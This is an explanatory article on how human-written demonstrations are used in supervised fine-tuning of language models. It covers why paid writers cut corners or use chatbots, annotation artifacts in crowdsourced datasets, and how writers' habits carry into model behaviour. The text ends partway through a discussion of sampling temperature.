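# Low-effort and chatbot-assisted writing in the demonstrations used to train language models

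## What written demonstrations are and how models are trained on them

A demonstration is an example answer written to show a language model how to respond to a request. Companies that build chatbots pay people to write these answers, then train a model to reproduce them. This is one of the steps that turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. These writers have reasons to save effort, and since late 2022 they have had chatbots that can do the writing for them. How much that matters depends on what a model learns from a demonstration and how many human-written demonstrations developers still use.

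Suppose the request is "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" A paid writer might submit this: "Put the cloth in the freezer for an hour, then scrape off what you can with a blunt knife. Lay the stain between two sheets of plain paper and press it with a warm iron, so that the paper soaks up the rest. Check the label first, because some synthetic fabrics melt." The request and the answer make one training example. The model receives no other information about the work, such as how long it took or whether the writer has tried the method.

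### Where demonstrations enter training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A pretrained model has learned a lot about wax and fabric, but it may continue the tablecloth question with five more household questions, because many web pages list questions that way. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on requests paired with answers, so that it learns to reproduce the answers token by token. After that, they usually train it on judgments of its own answers or on results that a computer can check.

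Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out this sequence in its best-known form. Their model was InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 before it released ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations. Then they collected preference comparisons, which are people's judgments of which of two answers is better. To gather many at once, they showed a contractor between four and nine answers to the same request and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was for each pair

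$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the request, *y_w* the answer the contractor preferred, *y_l* the other answer, *r* the score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. A lead of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73 percent chance that a person would choose that answer. The last step was reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

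Demonstrations kept some influence through that last step. The reward model started from the SFT model, and the researchers added a penalty at every token for drifting from the SFT model's probabilities. Writers' habits in the demonstrations can therefore reach the finished model, although later training can also remove them.

Developers do not need the human comparison when a computer can check the result. Each of Reflection's software tasks comes with a verifier, a program that tests the model's submissions. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. Developers can score work that has no such test, like a legal memo, against a commissioned rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer contains.

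### What the SFT loss measures

For one demonstration, the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is again the request, *y₁* to *y_T* are the tokens of the submitted answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters. At each position the model has the request and the writer's answer up to that point, and it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss looks only at the probability of the token that the writer in fact submitted. If the model gave "Put" a 5 percent chance of opening the tablecloth answer, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss; at 50 percent it would add about 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the total down.

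Developers commonly leave the request out of the sum. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), for example, fine-tuned models on 200,000 conversations and computed the loss on the assistant's responses alone. The sum usually includes a marker that ends the answer, so the model also learns from where the writer stopped.

The formula rewards matching whatever the writer submitted, regardless of its quality, so a wrong ironing temperature counts as much as a right one. Over many demonstrations, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the writers' mixture of habits. If 30 percent of the demonstrations open with the same stock phrase, that model opens with it about 30 percent of the time.

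The InstructGPT work offers a little evidence that a model's answers can improve even as its fit to held-out demonstrations gets worse. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The model began to overfit after the first pass, judged by its loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. The researchers chose their final SFT model by its reward model score.

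Quality therefore has to come from the choice of writers, filtering, or a different loss. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that records which annotator supplied each training label and replaces the ordinary loss with one that accounts for the annotator's expertise. According to the paper, most pipelines discard the annotator's identity before training, so standard SFT has no way to treat careful and careless writers differently.

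### Who writes them

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages people to produce training data for AI developers). A screening test measured applicants' sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful outputs. Those who passed went through onboarding, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They were told to skip very unclear requests.

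The contractors, a few dozen people working under close supervision, also wrote some of the requests, because few customers at the time sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. The SFT set had about 13,000 requests, and the comparison set had 33,000. Contractors preferred the answers of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone to those of GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and they liked the answers even more after the model was also trained on the comparisons.

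Other demonstrations have come from volunteers, who wrote the conversations for the open project OpenAssistant. Still others have come from crowdworkers, who are paid through an online platform for small, separately priced tasks. The researcher or company that commissions the tasks is called the requester. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the oldest large platform of this kind. Prolific grew by supplying participants for academic studies and has since moved into AI evaluation, according to Sacra's analyst note *Handshake Reinvents as Expert Data Provider*.

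In 2025 and 2026, the vendors' advertising has focused on specialists. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters offer attorneys as much as $400 an hour. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes the work based on interviews with more than 30 workers. The vendor Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people invented requests, wrote the ideal response to each, and then made a checklist of what made the response ideal. Each task took several hours. Workers often call the ideal response a "golden output". Some projects also ask for a "reasoning trace", in which the writer explains every step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

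In some jobs, people write only part of a demonstration. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a first-person account, describes mathematicians who read a model's reasoning, mark the first incorrect line and write a correct step in its place. The model then tries again from there, and typically needs up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution.

### How much human writing developers still buy

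Nobody has published a count. Most developers keep their post-training data (everything used after pretraining) private, as Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixing It in Post*. The public sources are technical reports from the more open developers, vendors' revenue figures, and accounts from workers and journalists.

The training sets described in the technical reports consist largely of answers that models generated. *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centred model, reports an SFT set of 22.2 million examples, about 1,700 times the number of requests in InstructGPT's. Roughly half of the answer tokens in the pool behind it are reasoning traces. People could not plausibly have written that much text.

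*Motif 3* (2026) describes an SFT set built mainly from Nemotron, a family of datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with collected and synthetic material added. The Nemotron chat data used in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* consisted of synthetic dialogues. *InfiX-V1* (2026) similarly combines public datasets with synthetic records of models at work, checked using rules, test runs and model graders. Reflection often took the SFT answers for Beam from older versions of its own model. This is distillation, the deliberate training of one model on another's outputs.

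People still contribute to these recipes, though often at a different stage. The custom part of the data in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) combines human-written requests with synthetic instructions from stronger models. The two large open SFT sets that Djuhera and colleagues compared, Tulu 3 with 0.94 million examples and SmolTalk with 1.04 million, also rely on models for much of their content, but Tulu 3 includes material from real users and from OpenAssistant. These examples all come from developers who publish their methods. The companies with the strongest models, which are the data vendors' main customers, may buy more human writing.

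Those customers are spending heavily. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi summarised in *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The document also shows that Mercor paid around two-thirds of this revenue to contractors, which implies some $400 million over six months. In November Mercor raised a further $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). At its competitor Handshake, annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

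But the revenue covers every kind of work, and much of that work is judging. Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade models' answers. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody distinguished between example outputs for a model to learn from and ways of measuring success, such as rubrics and tests, and called the latter "the most valuable". Foody has a commercial interest because Mercor sells both, but accounts from people doing the work mostly agree with him.

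Cox (2026), *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real user's request, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers from ChatGPT. Although this work involves writing, the contractors do not write the answers themselves. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes advertisements that ask for original, creative content, but three of the four journalists it interviewed had mainly labelled, reviewed or corrected material. The fourth had written rules and prompts for an editing tool.

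Human-written demonstrations are probably now a small share of SFT examples by count, at least outside the most secretive companies. Developers still pay for them, often bundled with a rubric, but their share of the budget is unknown. Even a small number of demonstrations could still have a large effect. *REALM* cites earlier work in which a small curated set matched sets orders of magnitude larger, and careless examples are diluted less in a small set.

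### Three ways to save effort

A writer who wants to finish the tablecloth question quickly can submit "Scrape it off and wash the cloth," which is true but nearly useless. Copying a paragraph from a household website takes about as little work and produces a longer answer. Both are low-effort writing, meaning text produced with less work than the task requires.

Another writer gives templated answers, which follow the same pattern for every request: a compliment on the question, some general tips, and an offer of further help. A reviewer who reads only one of them may find nothing wrong with it, because the repetition is visible only across many of the writer's answers.

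The writer can also paste the request into a chatbot and hand in the reply. Model-assisted writing is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote for the person who submits it. It is often long, fluent and correct, and it may be better than what the writer would have produced alone. But the buyer paid for a human answer, and training on this text amounts to distilling an unknown model. Dzieza reports that data vendors strictly forbid the practice, and Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that several contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs over it.

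Most measurements of these behaviours come from research tasks, in which a requester asks crowdworkers on a platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific to write something and then examines the submissions. These workers are similar to those who write training data, but the studies seldom measure training data itself, which vendors and developers rarely let outsiders inspect. The rates could be higher or lower among people who write training data, because their working conditions differ. Mercor's contractors work under software that tracks their computer use, and they can lose a comparatively well-paid job if a manager catches them. But they also told Dzieza that target times shrank as projects went on. One worker, whose allowance for a task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half, turned off the tracking software and asked a chatbot for help.

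## Why paid writers save effort

A contractor who turns off tracking software to ask a chatbot for help saves some hours but risks losing the job. Crowdworkers face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose an accepted task pays $1 and takes four minutes to do honestly, or $15 an hour. A chatbot cuts the work to one minute. If the writer can fill the other three minutes with equally well-paid tasks, the time saved is worth $0.75. Suppose also that the platform closes the account of anyone it catches, and that losing the account costs the writer $50. Cheating then pays on average if the chance of being caught is below 1.5 percent per task ($0.75 ÷ $50).

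In general, cheating pays when

$$v\,(t_h - t_c) > p\,L$$

where *v* is what a minute is worth to the writer, *t_h* and *t_c* are the minutes the task takes honestly and with a chatbot, *p* is the chance of detection on one task, and *L* is the loss that follows. The payment for the task drops out, because the writer collects it either way. Strictly, *p* is the extra risk that cheating adds. If a platform also suspends honest workers by mistake, those suspensions do nothing to deter cheating.

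Higher pay raises both what a writer loses if caught cheating and what each saved hour is worth. Suppose a specialist on $60 an hour would lose $10,000 of future work if caught, and a chatbot saves three hours on one long demonstration. The saved time is worth $180, so cheating is profitable on average if the chance of detection is below 1.8 percent. That threshold is nearly the same as the crowdworker's, although the specialist's loss would be 200 times as large.

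The same arithmetic applies to copying a paragraph or reusing a template, with different values for the time saved and the risk. It leaves out honesty and pride in the work, which keep many people from cheating whatever the odds of being caught. It also assumes that writers know *p*, but they can only guess it.

### Answers that are good enough

Few people work out a sum like this before each task. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon described a simpler habit, which he named satisficing, in which people take the first option they find that is good enough. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to surveys and proposed that respondents often settle for a satisfactory answer when finding the best one would take a lot of thought and motivation.

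Answering a question properly means understanding it, searching one's memory, forming a judgment and putting that judgment into words. In later work, Krosnick distinguished two degrees of satisficing. In the weak form, a respondent takes all these steps carelessly. In the strong form, the respondent skips the search and the judgment and gives something that only looks like an answer. Both become more likely as the question gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise.

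A weak satisficer who is asked how to get wax off a tablecloth writes down the first method that comes to mind without checking whether it would scorch the cloth. A strong satisficer writes that stains are best treated early and that results depend on the fabric. Neither is necessarily trying to deceive anyone. The standard they settle for depends partly on the reviewer, because a writer who has noticed that any answer over 50 words passes has little reason to write a good answer of 150 words.

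### Experiments on pay and quality

If writers skimp on effort because the pay is poor, higher pay should improve their work. Researchers tested this on Mechanical Turk well before chatbots could do such tasks. The experiments described here used tasks that researchers could score objectively, such as finding typos, and none asked workers to write text.

In one of their 2009 experiments, Mason and Watts assigned people to one of three rates of pay for putting shuffled traffic-camera images back in order. People on higher rates did more of the work, but no more accurately. In a survey afterwards, workers at every rate said fair pay would be more than they had received, and the better-paid workers named higher figures. They apparently used their own pay as the starting point for judging what the work was worth.

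Workers paid a fixed amount per task do better to hand in minimally acceptable work and move on to the next task, as Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) explain in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*. Their experiments paid a bonus of between 4 and 32 cents for reaching a target, such as spotting all five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus made no measurable difference to quality or effort, but changing it between tasks did. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, workers' scores dropped by about three-quarters of a point out of five relative to those of workers whose bonus stayed at 32 cents.

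*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that more money could improve quality. The researchers paid 1,000 workers $0.50 each to proofread an article containing 20 typos they had inserted. After workers accepted the task, a third were offered nothing extra, a third an unconditional $1 bonus, and a third a $1 bonus for finding 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. Both bonuses raised the average number of typos found by 1.3, but the conditional bonus cost less, with total pay of $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50.

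The researchers also told half of the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the basic payment. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos on average. Workers without the guarantee had apparently been putting in extra effort in case the requester rejected their work.

To explain these results, Ho and colleagues assume that a worker chooses the quality *q* that maximises

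$$w\,A(q) + b\,B(q) - c(q)$$

where *w* is the basic payment and *b* the bonus. *A(q)* and *B(q)* are the chances, as the worker sees them, of receiving each payment for work of that quality, and *c(q)* is the cost of producing it. If the basic payment is certain, *A(q)* equals 1 whatever the worker does, and raising *w* gives no reason to try harder. If the worker fears rejection, a higher payment makes rejection more costly and careful work more worthwhile. The cost can even be negative over some range, for people who enjoy the task or take satisfaction in doing it well.

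Differences in tasks, instructions and bonuses account for some of the disagreement between the experiments. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier studies had either easy tasks or instructions that told them how much work was enough. They also point out that the smallest bonus Yin and colleagues tested was four times the basic payment, and that the study had no group without a bonus. In Ho and colleagues' own proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus had little effect, and the gains levelled off as the bonus grew.

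Bonuses can improve work only if extra effort can improve the result. In the proofreading task, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found. For transcribing handwriting or heavily accented speech, Ho and colleagues found no significant link between time and accuracy, and bonuses had little or no effect.

Extra effort probably improves a demonstration, since a writer can check facts, test the advice or revise the draft. But the requester can only pay for an improvement they recognise. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments Using Crowdsourced Online Samples* warns against extending the earlier findings to work that researchers cannot score objectively. An explanation of how to treat a stain is work of this kind, because requesters cannot measure its quality by counting typos.

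### What chatbots changed

Reviewers who cannot measure quality directly tend to look for signs of effort. Length and fluency used to be reasonable signs, because a clear 200-word answer took most people several minutes to write, and someone who spent that long had usually thought about the question. Copying from a website was quicker, but a reviewer could find the original with a search engine.

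Before chatbots, the easiest way to save effort was to write less, which a reviewer could see at a glance. A chatbot produces 200 fluent words in seconds, and the text is usually new, so a search finds no source. In Ho and colleagues' terms, the cost of producing work that looks good has fallen to almost nothing, while the cost of checking whether it is right has fallen much less. A bonus for answers that impress a reviewer can therefore reward chatbot use.

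Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, offer some evidence that polished writing is no longer a reliable sign of attention. They paid crowdworkers to fill in a survey about drones and privacy, and flagged suspected chatbot users based on their copying and pasting and their own admissions. Two raters judged the flagged answers more polished and more detailed. On one open question, the median answer was 31 words for flagged participants and 12 for everyone else. Yet only 67 percent of the flagged participants correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just seen, compared with 91 percent of the others.

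Chatbots answered that question correctly when the researchers tested them, so the suspected users probably clicked through it themselves without reading carefully. But part of the gap may come from the platforms. Of the 46 flagged participants, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, whereas almost all the other participants came from Prolific. Researchers had complained about careless answers on Mechanical Turk for years before chatbots arrived.

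### Conditions in data work

Evidence about the people who produce training data comes mainly from labour groups and journalists. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States, with 15 follow-up interviews. AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, recruited respondents through social media and worker networks for the report, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The respondents included content writers, but also many people who rate search results or check models' answers.

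Their median wage was $15 an hour, the same as in the example above. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents said they were paid for that time. Training can also be unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation based on more than 50 interviews, describes a British contractor for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, who did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months. Those unpaid hours would reduce a rate of $15 an hour to $11.25.

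Low pay by itself affects a writer's decision to save effort less than one might expect, because it reduces the value of both the account and each saved minute. If both fall by a quarter, the threshold for saving effort stays the same. Unpaid waiting can weaken or strengthen the incentive to finish early. When the queue is empty, a writer who finishes early only waits longer, but when good tasks appear briefly and go to whoever is free, as workers on Mechanical Turk and Outlier describe, finishing early gives the writer a much better chance of getting one.

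Time limits have a clearer effect. In the US survey, 69 percent of respondents worked to an estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some projects pay nothing for a task that runs over. One Outlier worker told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document and running out of time before fixing the last error.

Suppose a task pays $15, expires after an hour and takes 70 minutes to do honestly. A writer who does it honestly runs out of time and earns nothing, while one who uses a chatbot finishes in 40 minutes and earns $15. If losing the account still costs $50, using the chatbot is the better choice as long as the chance of detection is below 30 percent, even without counting the 20 minutes saved. The writer could decline the task instead, but would earn nothing from it and might not find other work. More than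 60 percent of respondents said they sometimes skip tasks or pass them on because the allotted time is too short.

The threat of losing an account is also less effective when workers can't tell what would trigger it. About 31 percent of respondents had been suspended, most of them without pay, and 86 percent called the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. Uncertainty about acceptance made the proofreaders work harder, but they could reasonably assume that finding more typos would help. If rejections seem arbitrary, workers have little reason to think that extra care will prevent them.

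None of this means that most data workers want to do as little as possible. Respondents to the US survey valued the flexible hours, and many interviewees took pride in improving a model's answers. In *'Neither work nor leisure'*, Muldoon and Apostolidis (2023) surveyed 1,189 people in Britain who do small online tasks and found relatively high satisfaction despite the low pay. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 participants in online studies who said they used chatbots to polish their answers, not to create them. Someone who fears rejection for clumsy English has a reason to do this even if it takes longer. But interviewees may also be more willing to admit to polishing than to having a chatbot write their answers.

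### Saving minutes or saving thought

In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected chatbot users took longer over the survey than everyone else, with a median of 606 seconds against 372, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.118). Xu and Malkin had expected them to finish sooner, as they should if writers turn to chatbots to save time.

Several explanations could reconcile this with a wish to save time. The recorded time covered the whole survey, including any time spent on other websites, and the suspected users switched browser tabs more often. The two groups also came mostly from different platforms. The suspected users may have needed even longer without help, especially if they write English slowly. People also choose a chatbot because they expect it to save time, and they can be wrong. Xu and Malkin point to earlier research in which software developers overestimated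 how much AI sped up their work.

If people weigh the time saved by cheating against the loss from detection, they should cheat more on longer tasks, because cheating saves more time while the loss stays the same. Xu and Malkin also tested this by running a five-minute and a ten-minute version of the survey on Prolific, with 50 people in each and pay held at $15 an hour. They flagged four people in the short version and one in the long one. With counts this low, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of length, and ten minutes is short compared with the hours that some demonstrations take.

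Workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific were offered $1.25 for the same five-minute survey, yet suspected chatbot use was rare on Prolific and the norm on Mechanical Turk. Since the time and pay were the same, the difference must come from something else, such as who works on each platform, how much they value their accounts, or what they believe other workers do.

One reply, which Xu and Malkin raise as a possibility, is that writers want to save mental effort more than time. This fits the theory of satisficing, which concerns the effort of thinking. Suppose the crowdworker in the first example would give up $0.50 to avoid composing an answer. Even if the chatbot saved no time, cheating would be worthwhile if the chance of detection were below 1 percent. If it also saved the three minutes, that threshold would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 percent.

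The poor comprehension scores fit this explanation, since people who wanted to avoid thinking would also skim the paragraph and guess. The survey-length result does not support it, because a longer survey is more tiring as well as slower, and Xu and Malkin designed that comparison partly to test for fatigue. A better test would keep the length fixed and vary the difficulty of the questions. If writers use chatbots to avoid mental effort, they should use them most when they have to invent something, and more often towards the end of a long session.

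Writers have to invent much of a demonstration, especially when they make up the request as well as the answer. A chatbot does much of that thinking for them. A template does less, but writers who reuse one no longer have to decide how to begin each answer.

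## Short, copied and formulaic answers, and what a model learns from them

Crowdworkers reused formulas long before chatbots existed. Researchers first measured this in datasets that test whether a program understands language, for which crowdworkers wrote single sentences and questions. The datasets are public, and a few record which worker wrote each item, but they don't contain demonstrations.

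### Shortcuts in crowd-written sentences

One such test is natural language inference. A program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the dataset SNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers photo captions as premises and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. A second dataset, MultiNLI, used the same method with texts from more genres.

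In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether the answers could be predicted from the hypotheses alone. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses, using only words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premises, it should have done little better than always guessing the most common answer, which is right about a third of the time. It was right for 67.0 percent of SNLI's test set, and for 53.9 and 52.3 percent of MultiNLI's two test sets.

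To find the clues, the researchers calculated for each word and each kind of hypothesis

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{kind})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{kind})}$$

which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions but a certain word occurs in a contradiction nine times out of ten, the ratio is 2.7. Words like "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradictions, and general words like "animal" and "outdoors" to entailments.

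These words come from formulas that workers used to write hypotheses. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks who talks to two men on a loading dock, the entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are there. The neutral one is that the woman sells sticks to support her family, and the contradiction is that she takes no money for them. A worker can write all three for almost any caption by making a number vaguer, adding a purpose and adding "not". Other contradictions describe somebody sleeping, which rules out nearly every other activity, or mention a cat, because many of the captions were about dogs.

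Some workers apparently copied. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of the entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others, so workers probably made many of them by deleting words. (Mechanical Turk workers have also pasted from the source text in summarising tasks.)

Stronger models learned the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues trained three of the best inference models of the time and split SNLI's test set by whether the simple classifier had labeled each example correctly. The best of the three scored 93.4 percent on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7 percent on the rest.

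The researchers suggest that workers used these recipes to write quickly, but they did not watch anyone at work. Workers could also have picked up two of the recipes from SNLI's guidelines, which gave an example about two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors, and the neutral one described puppies running to catch a stick.

A hypothesis written to a formula can be correct. As with a templated answer, the problem appears only across many examples, so it is hard to filter out. For example, if a requester deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the hypothesis is *not* a contradiction.

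Other researchers soon found similar clues elsewhere. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference datasets, and that in six of them a model that was not shown the premise did better than guessing the most common answer. Later projects changed the writing task. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers had to write hypotheses that a current model would misjudge, so formulas the model had already learned were of little use. A model that was not shown the premise scored 51.0 percent on the first round and about 42 percent on the next two. But a model that was shown the premise scored only about 43 percent on those two rounds, so the low scores may be due as much to the difficulty of the data as to a lack of formulaic writing.

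### Writers' habits and requesters' examples

Even if workers don't share a formula, a dataset becomes repetitive when a few people write most of it. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this in three datasets that came with worker identifiers: MultiNLI (380 writers) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (84) and CommonsenseQA (132). The researchers fine-tuned BERT, then a widely used language model.

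Adding the writer's identifier to each example raised the model's accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MultiNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was less than two points and not statistically significant.

The model could also identify the writer from the text. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for those of MultiNLI, where the work was spread over more people.

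Finally, the researchers tested the model on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for five groups of these writers than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped for about half of the groups.

Geva and colleagues tested whether those writers' questions were simply harder. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved between 10 and 30 percent of the writer's questions into the training data. If the questions were inherently hard, a few examples should not help much. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MultiNLI.

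Requesters often recruit small groups like these because they do good work, so the results are not evidence of low effort. A model learns the habits of careful writers just as it learns a careless writer's template.

Some of the habits in crowdworkers' writing come from the requester's instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the sample questions in the instructions for 14 datasets with the questions that crowdworkers wrote. On average, 72.7 percent of the samples followed a single word pattern, as did about 61 percent of the collected questions. In one dataset about how long events last, all three samples began with "how long", as did 87.6 percent of the collected questions. In another, 36 percent of the samples and 59 percent of the collected questions asked for the name of a person or thing.

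To check whether the pattern was just the natural way to ask, the researchers had ten graduate students in language processing write questions from the instructions, either with or without the samples. "How long" questions made up 68 percent of the total with samples and 38 percent without. For questions about names, the figures were 32 and 8 percent. The test was small, but crowdworkers' hurry cannot explain the difference, because the participants were not crowdworkers.

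Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern. On six datasets, a small version of the language model T5 scored on average about 9 points lower on questions that broke the pattern than on those that followed it, and a larger version scored about 4 points lower. Today's models are thousands of times larger, so they may depend even less on such patterns to understand a question. Demonstrations are different because the developer trains the model to write like them. If a vendor's guidelines contain five sample answers that all begin by restating the request, many writers will probably begin their answers the same way, and a model trained on those answers will too.

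### Answer lengths in instruction sets

Length is the easiest property of a demonstration to measure. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 public sets of requests and answers by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on each. The table shows seven of these sets. The lengths are averages, apparently in tokens. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, on which LLaMA scored 42.3 percent before fine-tuning.

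| Training set | Source of the answers | Answer length | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | Existing research datasets | 31.2 | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| Dolly | People, from scratch | 91.3 | 13.7 | 45.6 |
| OpenAssistant | People, from scratch | 212.5 | 58.1 | 43.3 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 5.0 | 30.4 |
| Alpaca | A later GPT-3 model | 64.6 | 21.9 | 45.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
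| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 357.8 | 70.5 | 49.3 |

Human-written answers are not always shorter than chatbot-written ones. Chatbots wrote the longest answers but also some of the shortest, and OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote more than twice as much per answer as Dolly's writers. OpenAssistant's website had a progress bar that encouraged longer messages. Dolly's requests are also more than three times as long as OpenAssistant's, partly because many include a passage of text to draw the answer from, and such an answer can often be short.

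Flan V2 is the clearest example of short answers that don't reflect low effort. Researchers built it from existing test datasets, where the right answer is often a single word or phrase. The model trained on it had the highest MMLU score in the table but the lowest win rate, because it learned to answer briefly even when someone wanted an explanation.

Whether a short answer is low-effort depends on the request. "Do I use ice or the iron first?" needs only "Ice." But if the question is how to remove wax from a cloth, "Scrape it off and wash the cloth" omits the most important steps, freezing and ironing. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that for many requests the expected length is undefined. Unless the guidelines specify one, a reviewer cannot tell from a word count whether the writer was concise or in a hurry.

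### From 30 one-liners in 100 to 30 percent

Suppose 100 writers explain how to remove a stain, and 30 of them submit one-liners. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers such a request with a one-liner. The part of the average SFT loss that depends on this choice is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln(1-p) - 0.3\ln p$$

because 70 of the demonstrations reward the model for giving a full answer and 30 for giving a one-liner. At *p* = 0.5 this comes to 0.693, and at *p* = 0.1 to 0.765. The lowest point is where the slope is zero:

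$$\frac{0.7}{1-p} - \frac{0.3}{p} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.3$$

A model that gives one-liners 30 percent of the time has a loss of 0.611. If it gave them only 1 percent of the time, users would probably like it better, but its loss would be 1.389, more than twice as high. Because the loss is logarithmic, it rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to something that 30 writers did.

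The model gives a full answer seven times out of ten and a one-liner the other three, rather than answers of medium length. If users rate full answers 8 out of 10 and one-liners 2, the model's average rating is 6.2, well below a careful writer's.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that when every writer is equally likely to receive each request, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the average of the writers' behaviour. If developers sample its answers without adjustment, the model cannot do better on average than the best writer.

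The 30 percent figure is an approximation because the result assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern, and because real models keep some of their behavior from pretraining. If a request contains hints about who usually answers it, the model can also learn from those. For example, if hurried writers mostly pick short requests, the model will give most of its one-line answers to short requests.

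### How sampling and later training change the share

Developers can adjust the probabilities when the model writes. The usual setting is the temperature τ. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model chooses between a one-liner and a full answer with a single token, the share of one-liners becomes

$$p_\tau = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

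With *p* = 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the share of one-liners to 15.5 percent. At temperatures near zero, they disappear because the model always picks the more likely option.

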